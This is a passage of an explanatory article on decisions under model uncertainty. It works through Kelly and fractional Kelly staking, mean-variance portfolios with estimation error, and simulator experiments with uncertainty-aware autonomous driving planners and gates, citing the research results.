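Each of these rules compares acting with a fallback, so using one requires an estimate of what is lost by falling back. For a trader, the fallback is often to open no new position, which gives up the profit the trade would have made, and that profit can be large. In Sanderink's simulated trading of fewer than 100 American shares, a gate kept the strategy out of the market 47 per cent of the time. Over the final 14 months, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns) of 0.93 with the gate and 1.65 without it. The gate reduced the largest loss in a crisis only from 7.4 to 6.7 per cent.

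A trader with no position can abstain without risking a loss, however wrong the model is. Abstaining is less safe for a trader who already holds shares. Keeping them leaves the trader exposed to the market while the model is unsure, but selling them incurs fees and may push the price down.

A car is always in that second situation because it is already moving when it becomes unsure. Stopping in a live traffic lane removes one danger but creates another, which depends on the speed of the traffic, the distance to the car behind and whether its driver is paying attention. If a hard brake carries a 0.002 chance of a rear-end collision with a loss of 500, the expected loss from braking rises from 1 to about 2, and the hazard probability needed to justify braking doubles to 0.002. A car that estimates a hazard probability of 0.0015 should then drive on, though it should brake on an empty road.

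The system must therefore also predict the consequences of its fallback, and that prediction is uncertain too. Huang and colleagues allowed for this by randomly adding and removing obstacles when they computed the backup plan, to imitate errors in perception. On a real road, the same conditions may impair both the original prediction and the one about the fallback. Heavy spray that hides the lane ahead can also hide the lorry behind, so the car may have the most reason to stop when its estimate of the danger of stopping is least reliable.

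## How much should a trader stake on a forecast that may be wrong?

A trader can usually vary the size of a position instead of just choosing whether to trade. A gate that only decides whether to trade wastes information, because a forecast that barely passes triggers the same trade as one that passes easily. In *Investment sizing with deep learning prediction uncertainties for high-frequency Eurodollar futures trading*, Spears, Zohren and Roberts (2020) criticize academic tests of trading models for often allowing only three actions, which are selling one unit, doing nothing or buying one unit. They recommend a stake that varies continuously with the forecast and its uncertainty.

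A trader with a long position owns an asset and gains when its price rises. To take a short position, the trader borrows an asset and sells it, then gains if the price falls before they buy it back. A long-short portfolio buys the assets with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest, so gains and losses from a move in the whole market largely cancel out.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that returns 8 per cent a year with a volatility of 10 per cent, when government bills pay 3 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of (8 − 3) / 10, or 0.5. If the trader borrows at the same 3 per cent to double every position, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the ratio stays at 0.5. A trader therefore can't use the Sharpe ratio to decide how much to stake in total, although the ratio does depend on how the trader divides the money between trades.

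### The Kelly stake

Suppose a trader can repeatedly make a bet that wins with probability 0.6 and pays even money, a profit of 1 for every 1 staked. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent per bet. But one loss wipes the trader out, and the chance of surviving ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth instead. If the trader stakes a fraction f, each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so over many bets the average growth per bet settles at:

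G(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

At the maximum, the slope of G is zero:

p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1

A trader with a 60 per cent chance of winning should therefore stake 20 per cent of current wealth, and one with a 55 per cent chance should stake 10 per cent. At 50 per cent or less, the trader should not take the bet.

The table shows what happens when the trader confuses 55 and 60 per cent. The last column assumes that the trader starts with wealth of 1 and wins exactly the expected number of times.

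| True chance | Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet | Wealth after 200 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 10% | 0.0050 | 2.7 |
| 55% | 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 55% | 10% | 0.0150 | 20 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 0.0201 | 56 |

Overconfidence and underconfidence each reduce growth by about 0.0051 per bet. When the true chance of winning is 55 per cent, the best possible growth is only 0.0050 per bet, so the overconfident trader slowly loses money despite having a real advantage. The underconfident trader still keeps about three quarters of the best possible growth.

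For small stakes, a trader who bets k times the Kelly stake gets about 2k − k² times the maximum growth rate. Betting either half or one and a half times the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the maximum, but the larger bet is three times as volatile. Betting twice the Kelly stake gives no growth at all. A trader who is unsure of the right size therefore has good reason to err on the low side.

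In fractional Kelly staking, a trader bets a fixed share of the Kelly stake, most often half. Even a trader who knows the true odds may prefer this, because betting the full stake makes wealth swing wildly. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that three losses in a row at a stake of 20 per cent cut wealth roughly in half. Ziemba (2016) lists extremely large bets among the Kelly method's bad properties and discusses criticisms by the economist Paul Samuelson, who objected that not every investor wants the highest growth rate.

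### Staking on an estimated probability

Kelly's formula requires the true probability of winning, but a trader has only an estimate. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, worked out the best policy for a gambler who starts with a range of beliefs about the probability and updates them after each bet. For even-money bets, the gambler should put the average of those beliefs into the ordinary formula. The spread of the beliefs does not affect the current stake, because the expected growth rate G is linear in the probability p. An ensemble whose members estimate 0.5, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.7 therefore leads to the same stake, 20 per cent, as one whose members all estimate 0.6.

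Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a bettor should shrink the stake when the probability is uncertain. The approximate size of the reduction takes only a few lines to derive. Let s be the stake the bettor would choose with the true probability, and suppose that errors in the estimate scatter the calculated stake around s with variance v. The bettor stakes a share k of whatever the formula gives. For small stakes, growth is about s × stake − ½ stake², so its average is:

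k s² − ½ k² (s² + v), which is highest at k = s² / (s² + v)

With a true probability of 0.7, s is 0.4. If the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.2, the calculated stake has a standard error of 0.4 and k is one half. If the probability's standard error is only 0.05, k is 0.94. Morse recalculated the model numerically in *Fractional Kelly* and also got about half the Kelly stake in the first case and nearly the full stake in the second. The formula is awkward to use because s is unknown and the bettor must estimate that too.

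Baker and McHale tested several versions of the correction in simulations and on tennis bets, where shrunken stakes did better than the raw Kelly stake. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, also got smaller stakes in the cases they studied, though the size of the cut depended heavily on how they scored mistakes.

In the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*, which recommends the correction, a reader named Abram objected that a calibrated probability already reflects the uncertainty. If the bets that a trader gives a 60 per cent chance win 60 per cent of the time, the full Kelly stake gives the highest growth, however unsure the trader feels about each bet. The post's author replied that he had been assuming calibrated probabilities all along, and on that assumption Abram is right about growth.

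The two results differ because Baker and McHale fix the true probability and average over the estimates a bettor might have made, while Browne and Whitt fix the bettor's evidence and average over the probabilities that might be true. A raw estimate can be unbiased for a given true probability and still be too high, on average, for the bets a trader chooses to make.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of winning each of 1,000 even-money bets that are all really coin tosses, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. By luck, about 160 of the estimates will be above 55 per cent, averaging 57.6 per cent. A trader who acts only on these is selecting the estimates with the largest upward errors, and will stake about 15 per cent of current wealth on each coin toss. The trader's wealth will shrink at a long-run rate of more than 1 per cent per bet.

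A Bayesian trader would correct the estimates before betting. If true advantages vary from bet to bet around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimates add an independent error of the same size, on average only half of any apparent advantage is real. The trader should read an estimate of 60 per cent as 55 per cent and make the full Kelly bet of 10 per cent. A second trader who believes the raw estimate but bets half the Kelly stake also stakes 10 per cent. Shrinking the stake here compensates for a probability that wasn't calibrated for these bets.

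If calibration is the problem, a trader can check it against past bets, but it takes about 400 bets to distinguish a true win rate of 55 per cent from one of 60 per cent with a margin of two standard errors. A high-frequency trader might collect these in minutes, while someone who bets once a month would need 33 years, and the odds might well change in that time.

Market prices offer another correction. If q is the probability at which the market's odds would be fair, the Kelly stake is:

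f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Before the 2020 American presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90 per cent. Under the Kelly criterion, a trader who fully trusted FiveThirtyEight should have staked (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 75 per cent of their wealth, on this one event. If they had trusted both sources equally, they would have put the probability at 75 per cent and staked 37.5 per cent of their wealth. Morse shows that giving weight k to one's own probability and 1 − k to the market's always produces k times the full Kelly stake. Half Kelly therefore suits a trader who thinks the market price and the model are equally informative but reflect different information.

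The benefit of a smaller stake depends on how the errors arise. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, simulated races with two, ten or thirty horses in four experiments of 2,500 trials each, and added up the expected logarithmic growth. A bettor who knew the true probabilities would have had a total of 27.5. Using the estimates instead reduced this to 18.1, about a third less. Averaging over the uncertainty in the model's coefficients raised it only to 18.5. Half Kelly staking produced 13.3, far less than the full stake.

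This result is weaker evidence against half Kelly than it seems, because Metel drew the true coefficients at random around the estimates. The estimates were therefore right on average given what the bettor knew, so a smaller stake had little overconfidence to correct. The result is close to what Browne and Whitt's analysis would predict. Real estimates scatter around the truth, and a bettor then picks the most attractive of them, so the simulation is a poor test of half Kelly for someone who uses raw estimates. It does show how much growth half Kelly gives up when the probabilities are already good.

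### Where the uncertainty enters the formula

Returns on shares can take many values, so traders usually work with a forecast μ of the return above the risk-free rate and a variance σ². A mean-variance investor chooses the stake w that maximises expected return minus a penalty for risk:

w μ − ½ γ w² σ², which is highest at w = μ / (γ σ²)

Here γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. For small returns, a γ of 1 gives nearly the Kelly stake and a γ of 2 gives half of it. For the same forecast, doubling a share's volatility cuts the stake to a quarter.

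Suppose a share has returned an average of 1 per cent a month above the risk-free rate over 100 months, with a volatility of 10 per cent. If the investor uses that average as the forecast, its standard error is 10/√100, or 1 per cent. The investor could deal with this error in several ways. With a γ of 1, they lead to very different stakes:

| Treatment of the standard error | Calculation | Stake as a share of wealth |
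|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.01 / 0.01 | 100% |
| Add its square to the variance | 0.01 / 0.0101 | 99% |
| Shrink the forecast halfway to zero | 0.005 / 0.01 | 50% |
| Subtract it from the forecast | 0 / 0.01 | 0% |

In the second row, the standard error is as large as the forecast itself, but it hardly matters because its square is only 0.0001, while the variance of a single month's noise is 0.01. This may be why Spears and colleagues found that adding model uncertainty to the variance barely changed their Sharpe ratios. An engineer who adds a compute-heavy ensemble to a trading system and feeds its disagreement into the variance can expect little benefit.

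The second row is what Bayesian averaging gives for an investor with no prior opinion about the average return. In *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable* (2000), Nicholas Barberis applied this approach to investors with long horizons, for whom the error matters far more. Noise in one month tends to offset noise in another, but an error in the average return recurs every month. Over T months, the variance from noise grows with T and the variance from the error grows with T². If the investor in the example buys and holds, and compounding is ignored, the stake becomes:

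w = μ / (γ (σ² + T × standard error²))

This gives 99 per cent of wealth for a month, 89 per cent for a year and 45 per cent for ten years. Barberis let returns be partly predictable, which makes shares look safer over long periods. He found that long-horizon investors should still hold substantially more in shares than short-horizon investors, but could hold far too much if they ignored the estimation error.

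Model uncertainty can also matter more when a fund holds many shares. Suppose a fund holds 100 shares in equal amounts, each with a volatility of 10 per cent and independent noise. The variance from noise falls to 0.01/100, or 0.0001. If one model made all the forecasts and they all share its error of 1 per cent, the variance from that error is still 0.0001. Model uncertainty is now half of the total variance, so allowing for it halves the stake. Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* that treating the errors on different shares as independent vastly understates the uncertainty.

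An ambiguity-averse investor, who dislikes unknown odds for their own sake, subtracts from the forecast. In the approach of Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), which Liao and colleagues extend to neural networks, the investor puts a confidence interval around the expected return and chooses the stake that is best under the worst value in it. If the interval extends c standard errors (written SE) each way, the stake in a single asset is:

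- (μ − c × SE) / (γ σ²) if μ is above c × SE, which is a long position
- (μ + c × SE) / (γ σ²) if μ is below −c × SE, which is a short position
- zero otherwise

This rule determines both whether to trade and how much to stake. The investor takes no position whenever the interval includes zero, whereas adding to the variance can never reduce a stake to zero. The range of forecasts that lead to no position widens as the uncertainty grows.

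Shrinkage and ambiguity aversion can give the same stake for one forecast and different stakes for others. In the example, an investor who sets c to a half would stake 50 per cent, the same as in the third row of the table. If the forecast rose to 3 per cent with the same standard error, shrinking it by half would give a stake of 150 per cent, while subtracting half a standard error would give 250 per cent. With a forecast of 0.4 per cent, the stakes would be 20 per cent and zero respectively. The choice of c has a large effect, and theory doesn't determine it. A Bayesian investor can at least estimate the right amount of shrinkage from how past forecasts turned out.

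### Many assets, and the case for equal weights

Forecast errors do more damage when a formula compares similar assets. Suppose two shares each have a volatility of 10 per cent, their returns have a correlation of 0.9, and their forecast returns are 1 and 0.8 per cent. With a γ of 1, the mean-variance formula puts 147 per cent of wealth into the first share and sells short 53 per cent in the second. If both forecasts were 0.9 per cent, the formula would put 47 per cent into each. The large long and short positions come from a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the forecasts. If the forecasts are averages over the same 100 months, the standard error of that gap is 0.45 points.

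Kan and Zhou, in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (2007), showed that an investor who has to estimate returns and risks should not hold only cash and the portfolio that looks best on those estimates. They add a third component, the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. It requires no return forecasts, so errors in them can't distort it, and the investor gives it more weight when the forecasts are poor. The Black-Litterman model takes a related approach, starting from the returns implied by market prices and moving them further towards the investor's forecasts when those forecasts are more certain. Spears (2024), in *Topics in Bayesian machine learning for finance*, interprets the Black-Litterman model as a Bayesian method and relates the uncertainty of each forecast to noise or model uncertainty.

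*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) provides the strongest evidence against elaborate formulas. It compared 14 portfolio models, including several designed to handle estimation error, with dividing the money equally among all the assets. Equal weighting may be far from the best portfolio, but it has no estimation error because it requires no estimates. Across seven data sets, no model consistently had a better Sharpe ratio than equal weights. The paper also calculated that, for typical American shares, the basic mean-variance formula would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets.

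Several replies attribute this result to the inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that the poor results came from estimating expected returns over short rolling periods, and that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when the estimates came from longer histories or simple assumptions. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, objected that the comparison focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. Their own low-turnover methods, one of which weights assets by volatility alone, beat equal weights even with high trading costs. Volatility is much easier to estimate than average returns, so a method that relies on it should suffer less from estimation error.

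These replies don't overturn the finding that past average returns are a weak basis for choosing a portfolio, but they suggest that a trader with better forecasts shouldn't settle for equal weights. In *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), Tu and Zhou combined equal weights with an optimised portfolio, in proportions that depend on the estimation error, and the mixture beat equal weights in most of their tests. Like the bettor who averages a model's probability with the market's, an investor who does this moves towards a position that doesn't depend on the model, and moves further when the model is less reliable.

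## Do cars that act on their own uncertainty crash less in experiments?

An investor who distrusts a forecast can move part of the way towards equal weights, but a car has to commit to one path, and averaging two good paths can produce a bad one. If a network gives equal probability to steering left and right around a stationary vehicle, the average steering angle would take the car straight into it. Researchers have instead used uncertainty to trigger alarms, rule out risky manoeuvres and choose between complete paths. In simulators, these methods have usually reduced crashes in the situations researchers chose to test. There is much less evidence about how often they make a car brake unnecessarily. Two planners from 2025 also improved more by staying on the road and driving smoothly than by avoiding collisions.

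### Alarms before a crash

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested whether a network's uncertainty rises before it crashes. They trained two end-to-end controllers, which turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, on about 24,500 images from Udacity's driving simulator. One network predicted the angle as a number and crashed about twice per lap. The other chose among 200 narrow ranges of angle and crashed at most about once per lap. They measured each network's uncertainty with 128 dropout passes per image, which a desktop computer could run fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six images a second.

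The team tested whether uncertainty was high when the steering was wrong. On each of 200 images, they drew a line in the predicted steering direction and marked the angle unsafe if the line left the road. Disagreement between the dropout passes scored 0.77 at separating unsafe angles from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variance of the network that predicted a number scored 0.64.

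The team then let the car drive until it crashed and compared the disagreement a few seconds before each crash with the disagreement before ordinary driving. The signal was clearest three seconds before a crash. They plotted the share of crashes caught against the share of false alarms and chose an alarm threshold that favoured catching crashes over avoiding false alarms. It caught 73 per cent of crashes and gave a false alarm in 28 per cent of ordinary moments. In the first five crashes, disagreement first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash. The simulated car drove at about 15 miles an hour, so even three seconds gave it 20 metres to stop.

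These rates are probably optimistic, because the team chose both the threshold and the three-second gap using the same recordings that produced the rates. A false-alarm rate of 28 per cent is also high when crashes are rare. If one moment in 100 comes three seconds before a crash, 10,000 moments would produce 73 correct alarms and 2,772 false ones, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. Nothing in the simulator responded to the alarm, so the experiment couldn't show whether the alarm would have prevented any crashes.

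A follow-up connected the alarm to the brakes. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their gate draws many settings of a Bayesian network's weights and checks how many of them agree with the chosen steering angle:

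decision confidence = share of draws whose angle lies within ε of the chosen angle

If confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted its operator. Below 0.6, it braked and asked the operator to take over. It also slowed down if confidence was above 0.7 but the disagreement between draws was high.

In unfamiliar conditions, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision was 0.00 without the gate and 0.90 with it, each with a margin of 0.05. On the road where the network had trained, the car with the gate was safe in every run and never signaled the operator to take over. The second result matters because a car that stopped everywhere would also avoid the obstacle.

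The jump from 0.00 to 0.90 is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but the way the team set the thresholds favoured the gate. They first let the car approach the obstacle many times without a gate, saw that uncertainty rose sharply as it got closer, and set the thresholds to detect that rise. They then tested the gate on the same kind of scene. The result shows that a gate can catch a failure its designers have already seen, which is easier than catching one they haven't thought of.

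The same paper gives a way to estimate how safe a controller is over a fixed period. Its measure is the probability that the car stays within a safe region at every step from 0 to T:

safety = P(the car is in the safe region at every step k ≤ T)

An engineer simulates the scene n times and counts the share of safe runs. The estimate is within θ of the true probability, except with a chance of at most γ, if:

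n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With θ and γ both at 0.05, this takes 738 runs. Reducing θ to 0.01 raises that to 18,445. The engineer knows the number in advance and can do all the runs in parallel. However, the guarantee covers only the simulator, scene and period chosen. A margin of 0.05 is also wide for driving, because an estimate of 1.00 would still allow a crash at one roundabout in 20.

Michelmore and colleagues used this method on a roundabout, with three approximations to a Bayesian network, all trained in clear weather at noon. The dropout network was perfect in those conditions but failed badly in rain, which brought its overall safety down to 0.58. A network that fits a bell curve to each weight scored 0.91 across all weather conditions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, is in theory the most exact of the three, but it scored lower, at 0.77, because its predictions were widely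 spread and took more of its paths off the road.

### Steering away from uncertainty

A gate changes the car's behaviour abruptly when uncertainty crosses a threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), Lütjens, Everett and How avoided this by making uncertainty one of the costs of each action. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle that stands in for a pedestrian. It considers 11 headings and takes the one with the lowest cost:

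cost = 200 × variance + 25 × average collision probability + 2 × time to goal

The averages and variances come from five networks with 20 dropout passes each, which together take 32 milliseconds. Suppose going straight on and swerving both have an average collision probability of 0.1, but the variance is 0.04 for going straight on and 0.01 for swerving. Going straight on reaches the goal in 5 seconds and swerving in 6. Without the variance term, going straight on scores 12.5 and swerving 14.5, where lower is better, so the vehicle goes straight on. With the term, the scores are 20.5 and 16.5, so it swerves. The vehicle can therefore keep away from an obstacle it is unsure about without stopping. Lütjens and colleagues point out that stopping can itself be dangerous on a motorway.

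They compared this vehicle with one trained without the variance term, and corrupted the observations in ways that neither had met in training:

| Test | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the vehicle without the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.36 | About the same |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
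| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four altered tests, and collisions fell in three of them. The two vehicles also learned differently, which slightly confounds the comparison. Early in training, the variance term had the opposite sign and rewarded one of them for trying uncertain actions. This probably matters little, since they did about equally well under training conditions.

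The method failed to detect a change in pedestrian behaviour, which is the danger the paper opens with. Lütjens and colleagues trained a vehicle with cooperative pedestrians, who step aside, and tested it with uncooperative ones, who don't. Its uncertainty hardly rose. They suggest that dropout may underestimate uncertainty, or that the uncooperative pedestrians resembled those in training, because cooperative ones also walk in a straight line when they are far away. If the second explanation is right, a better uncertainty measure may not help, since an uncooperative pedestrian's position and velocity look normal until there is little time left to avoid a collision.

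In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) tested a gate that blocks uncertain actions by a simulated 16-metre lorry on a three-lane, one-way motorway. The lorry learned by trial and error, with rewards for speed and penalties for collisions and near misses. Ten networks estimate the future reward from each of ten actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. The gate blocks any action for which the standard deviation of the ten estimates, divided by their mean, exceeds 0.02. The lorry takes the best remaining action, or brakes hard if none remains.

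In ordinary traffic, this ratio settled at about 0.01 for the actions the lorry chose, so the team set the threshold at 0.02. They didn't tune it on the failures they later tested, so this test is fairer than the one with the stationary vehicle in CARLA.

In the team's main example, a vehicle has stopped 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocks the next lane. No vehicle in training had stood still. A lorry controlled by a single standard network braked too late and crashed. The average estimate of the ten networks would also have led to a crash, because it favoured driving on. The gate prevented this by ruling out that action as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range. The lorry was driving at 25 metres a second and needed about 78 metres to stop.

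In another example, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres a second, far above any speed in training. The single network moved the lorry into that lane and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave the lane change the highest average reward, but its uncertainty was just over 0.025, so the gate blocked the move until the car had passed. A threshold of 0.03 might well have let the lorry pull out. With oncoming vehicles, uncertainty exceeded 0.2, so the margin was much wider.

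Hoel and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and give no collision rate for unfamiliar traffic. They also switched the gate off during the ordinary test drives, so those drives don't show how often the gate would make a lorry brake hard unnecessarily.

### Robust imitative planning

The most thorough of these experiments is in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020). Its method, robust imitative planning, applies the pessimistic rule for ensembles to whole paths.

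It starts with an imitation model, a network that learns from recordings of an expert driver. Given a scene x and a candidate path y, which is a list of future positions s₁ to s_T, the model scores how likely the expert would be to drive that path:

log q(y | x) = Σ_t log N(s_t; μ_t, Σ_t)

The network predicts a normal distribution N for each position, computing its mean μ_t and spread Σ_t from the scene and the earlier positions. Training adjusts the network's weights to give the recorded paths the highest possible scores. Filos and colleagues train several such models, each with different random initial weights and a different random sample of the recordings.

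The planner then looks for the path with the best combined score. It can use the lowest score that any model gives the path, or the average score:

worst case: choose y to maximise min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y)

average: choose y to maximise (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y)

The last term rewards paths that end near the destination. The variance of the models' scores for a path is the measure of model uncertainty.

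Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts arrives at one, and three models score three paths that all end equally near the goal:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −3 | −11 | −5 | −11 | 18.7 |
| Round the island, cutting the corner | −5 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −5 | 2 |
| Slowly round the island | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

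A planner with only model 1 drives straight over the island. A planner using the average rule goes round it and cuts the corner, while one using the worst-case rule goes round slowly. The average rule is more cautious than it sounds because it averages logarithms, so one very low score can be enough to reject a path. If the planner averaged the probabilities themselves, it would choose the path over the island, which would score 0.14 against 0.05 and 0.01 for the other two. The average rule's caution may be why the two rules performed so similarly in the experiments.

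The planner starts with a rough path and adjusts it in small steps that raise the score. Choosing instead from a fixed list of 64 typical paths from the training data made planning 20 times faster and worked equally well on familiar roads, but it was useless on unfamiliar ones.

The team first used nuScenes, a set of real recordings from Boston and Singapore, to test how closely each method's path matched the driver's. In Boston, the average error was 3.64 metres for a single model and 3.29 metres for the worst-case rule. An optimistic rule, which uses the highest score from any model, had an error of 3.53 metres, so about a third of the improvement was possible without any caution. No car acted on these predictions, and the team couldn't ensure that the test scenes were unfamiliar.

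The researchers built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator. All the planners learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then drove through sharp turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town, all of which differed from the training data. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
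|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The optimistic planner (second row) uses the same ensemble as the two cautious ones, but it did no better overall than a single model and did worst of all at roundabouts. The cautious planners' improvement must therefore come from how they use the models' disagreement, not just from having several models.

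The gain over a single model on abnormal turns is uncertain because it is about as large as the standard errors, which are 11 to 14 percentage points. The gains on hills and roundabouts are clearer. In the busy town, another planner with access to the simulator's record of the scene succeeded on 65.5 per cent of trips, slightly more than either cautious rule.

The cautious rules also didn't always have the fewest infractions per kilometre. On abnormal turns, the average rule had more than a single model did (7.86 against 5.56 on the paper's scale), though both figures have large margins of error. A planner can have a low infraction rate and still have a low success rate if it often drives a long way before failing to reach its destination.

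At roundabouts, even the best planner failed on 58 per cent of trips. The worst-case rule scores each path by its most pessimistic model and picks the path with the best score, which can still be a bad path. Filos and colleagues show examples in which the ensemble's high variance alerted the car to the problem, but the car still couldn't find a safe path. They also examined 50 crashes and found that, four seconds beforehand, the variance was a useful warning but the single model's score was not.

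They therefore added a variant in which the car requests an expert's path when the variance of its own chosen path exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's path and adds it to its training data. On the tasks where the original planner had done worst, success rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which responded immediately, whereas a person would need time to notice the request and understand the scene. The method can also lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem the paper doesn't solve.

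### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Newer planners usually estimate uncertainty inside one large network, partly to avoid the extra computation an ensemble needs. Two examples from 2025 use NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a planner a scene from a recorded drive and has it propose a path for the next few seconds. NAVSIM scores the path out of 100 for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and other qualities. The other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the planner does.

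Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, used only cameras. Their network draws a map of the scene from above and predicts a noise level for the scores of each pixel's possible classes, such as road or pavement. Averaging over random draws of that noise gives p, the probability that the car can drive there, and noisier pixels tend to get less extreme values. If H is the entropy of p in bits, the pixel's safety score is:

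safety score = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

A pixel with p = 0.9 scores 0.71, and one with p = 0.6 scores 0.50. The planner judges each path by its lowest-scoring pixel. Since H depends only on p, the formula never changes the ranking of pixels and only makes the planner favour clear road more strongly. Most of the useful information must therefore already be in p.

In *Mimir*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2025) estimated the uncertainty of the point the car should reach in four seconds. One part of their system chooses this goal and predicts how far off it may be. Another part plans a path towards the goal, giving it less influence when its predicted error is large. They tried both normal and Laplace distributions for the error. The training penalty grows with the square of the error under a normal distribution, so a few very bad goals can dominate, but only in proportion to the error under a Laplace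 distribution.

Both papers report results with and without the uncertainty estimate, so readers can see what the estimate added. The two planners were scored on different test sets, so scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Planner | Score without uncertainty | Score with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SUPER-AD, without its lane-keeping rule | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| SUPER-AD, with its lane-keeping rule | 67.8 | 69.7 |
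| Mimir, normal distribution | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Mimir, Laplace distribution | 31.1 | 33.3 |

In SUPER-AD, using uncertainty therefore added about 2 to 3 points on difficult scenes. Giving the planner the map without uncertainty had added more, almost 7 points. Another version, which represented the road as lines and estimated their uncertainty, scored slightly worse than the planner with no map.

Xing and colleagues report that Mimir scored 34.6 points, nearly 20 per cent more than the best earlier planner's 28.9. Of those 5.7 extra points, 2.2 came from adding the goal, 2.2 from the Laplace distribution and 1.3 from predicting the next goal in advance. Even the 2.2 points from the Laplace distribution may not all be due to uncertainty, because the same step also moves the goal to a better place. Testing a version that kept the improved goal but ignored its predicted error would show how much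 of the gain is due to uncertainty.

Both planners improved mainly on measures other than collisions. The benchmark has a separate score for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault. Adding the Laplace distribution to Mimir raised this score by only 0.6 points on real scenes and 0.7 on synthetic ones, while the score for keeping successive paths consistent rose by 8.0 and 10.4. The finished Mimir had a lower collision-avoidance score than the planner it builds on for real scenes (95.6 against 96.8) and about the same score for synthetic ones. In SUPER-AD, the map and its uncertainty together raised the score for staying on the road from 73.4 to 84.6, but the collision-avoidance score only from 95.6 to 95.8.

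Both planners also measure noise uncertainty, which may not rise in unfamiliar places. Ryu and colleagues propose adding uncertainty from the model itself in future work.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, uses both kinds of uncertainty, but to make training safer. Their simulated car learns by trial and error to cross junctions without traffic lights. If either kind of uncertainty is high compared with its recent values, an expert briefly takes over, then can't take over again for a period. This prevents the rapid switching that Kumari and colleagues avoided with a waiting time.

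Success was 5 to 7 per cent better than with the underlying learning algorithm. That gain combines the benefit of having an expert with the benefit of asking at the right moment. A comparison with the same amount of advice given at random would separate the two. The relative threshold suits training because nobody knows beforehand what a high value is, but it would work poorly in a finished car. If the threshold were the 95th percentile of recent values, about one moment in 20 would exceed it even on an easy road, while a long stretch of unfamiliar road would soon count as normal.

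### The missing cost of caution

The gates and the variance penalty were both tested against cars that took no extra care, so some of the benefit might come from being more careful in general. A car that always kept another metre from pedestrians might also have had fewer collisions when Lütjens and colleagues hid the pedestrians' velocity. To show that the uncertainty estimate itself is useful, an experiment needs a comparison car that is equally slow or keeps an equal distance on average, but has no estimate of its uncertainty.

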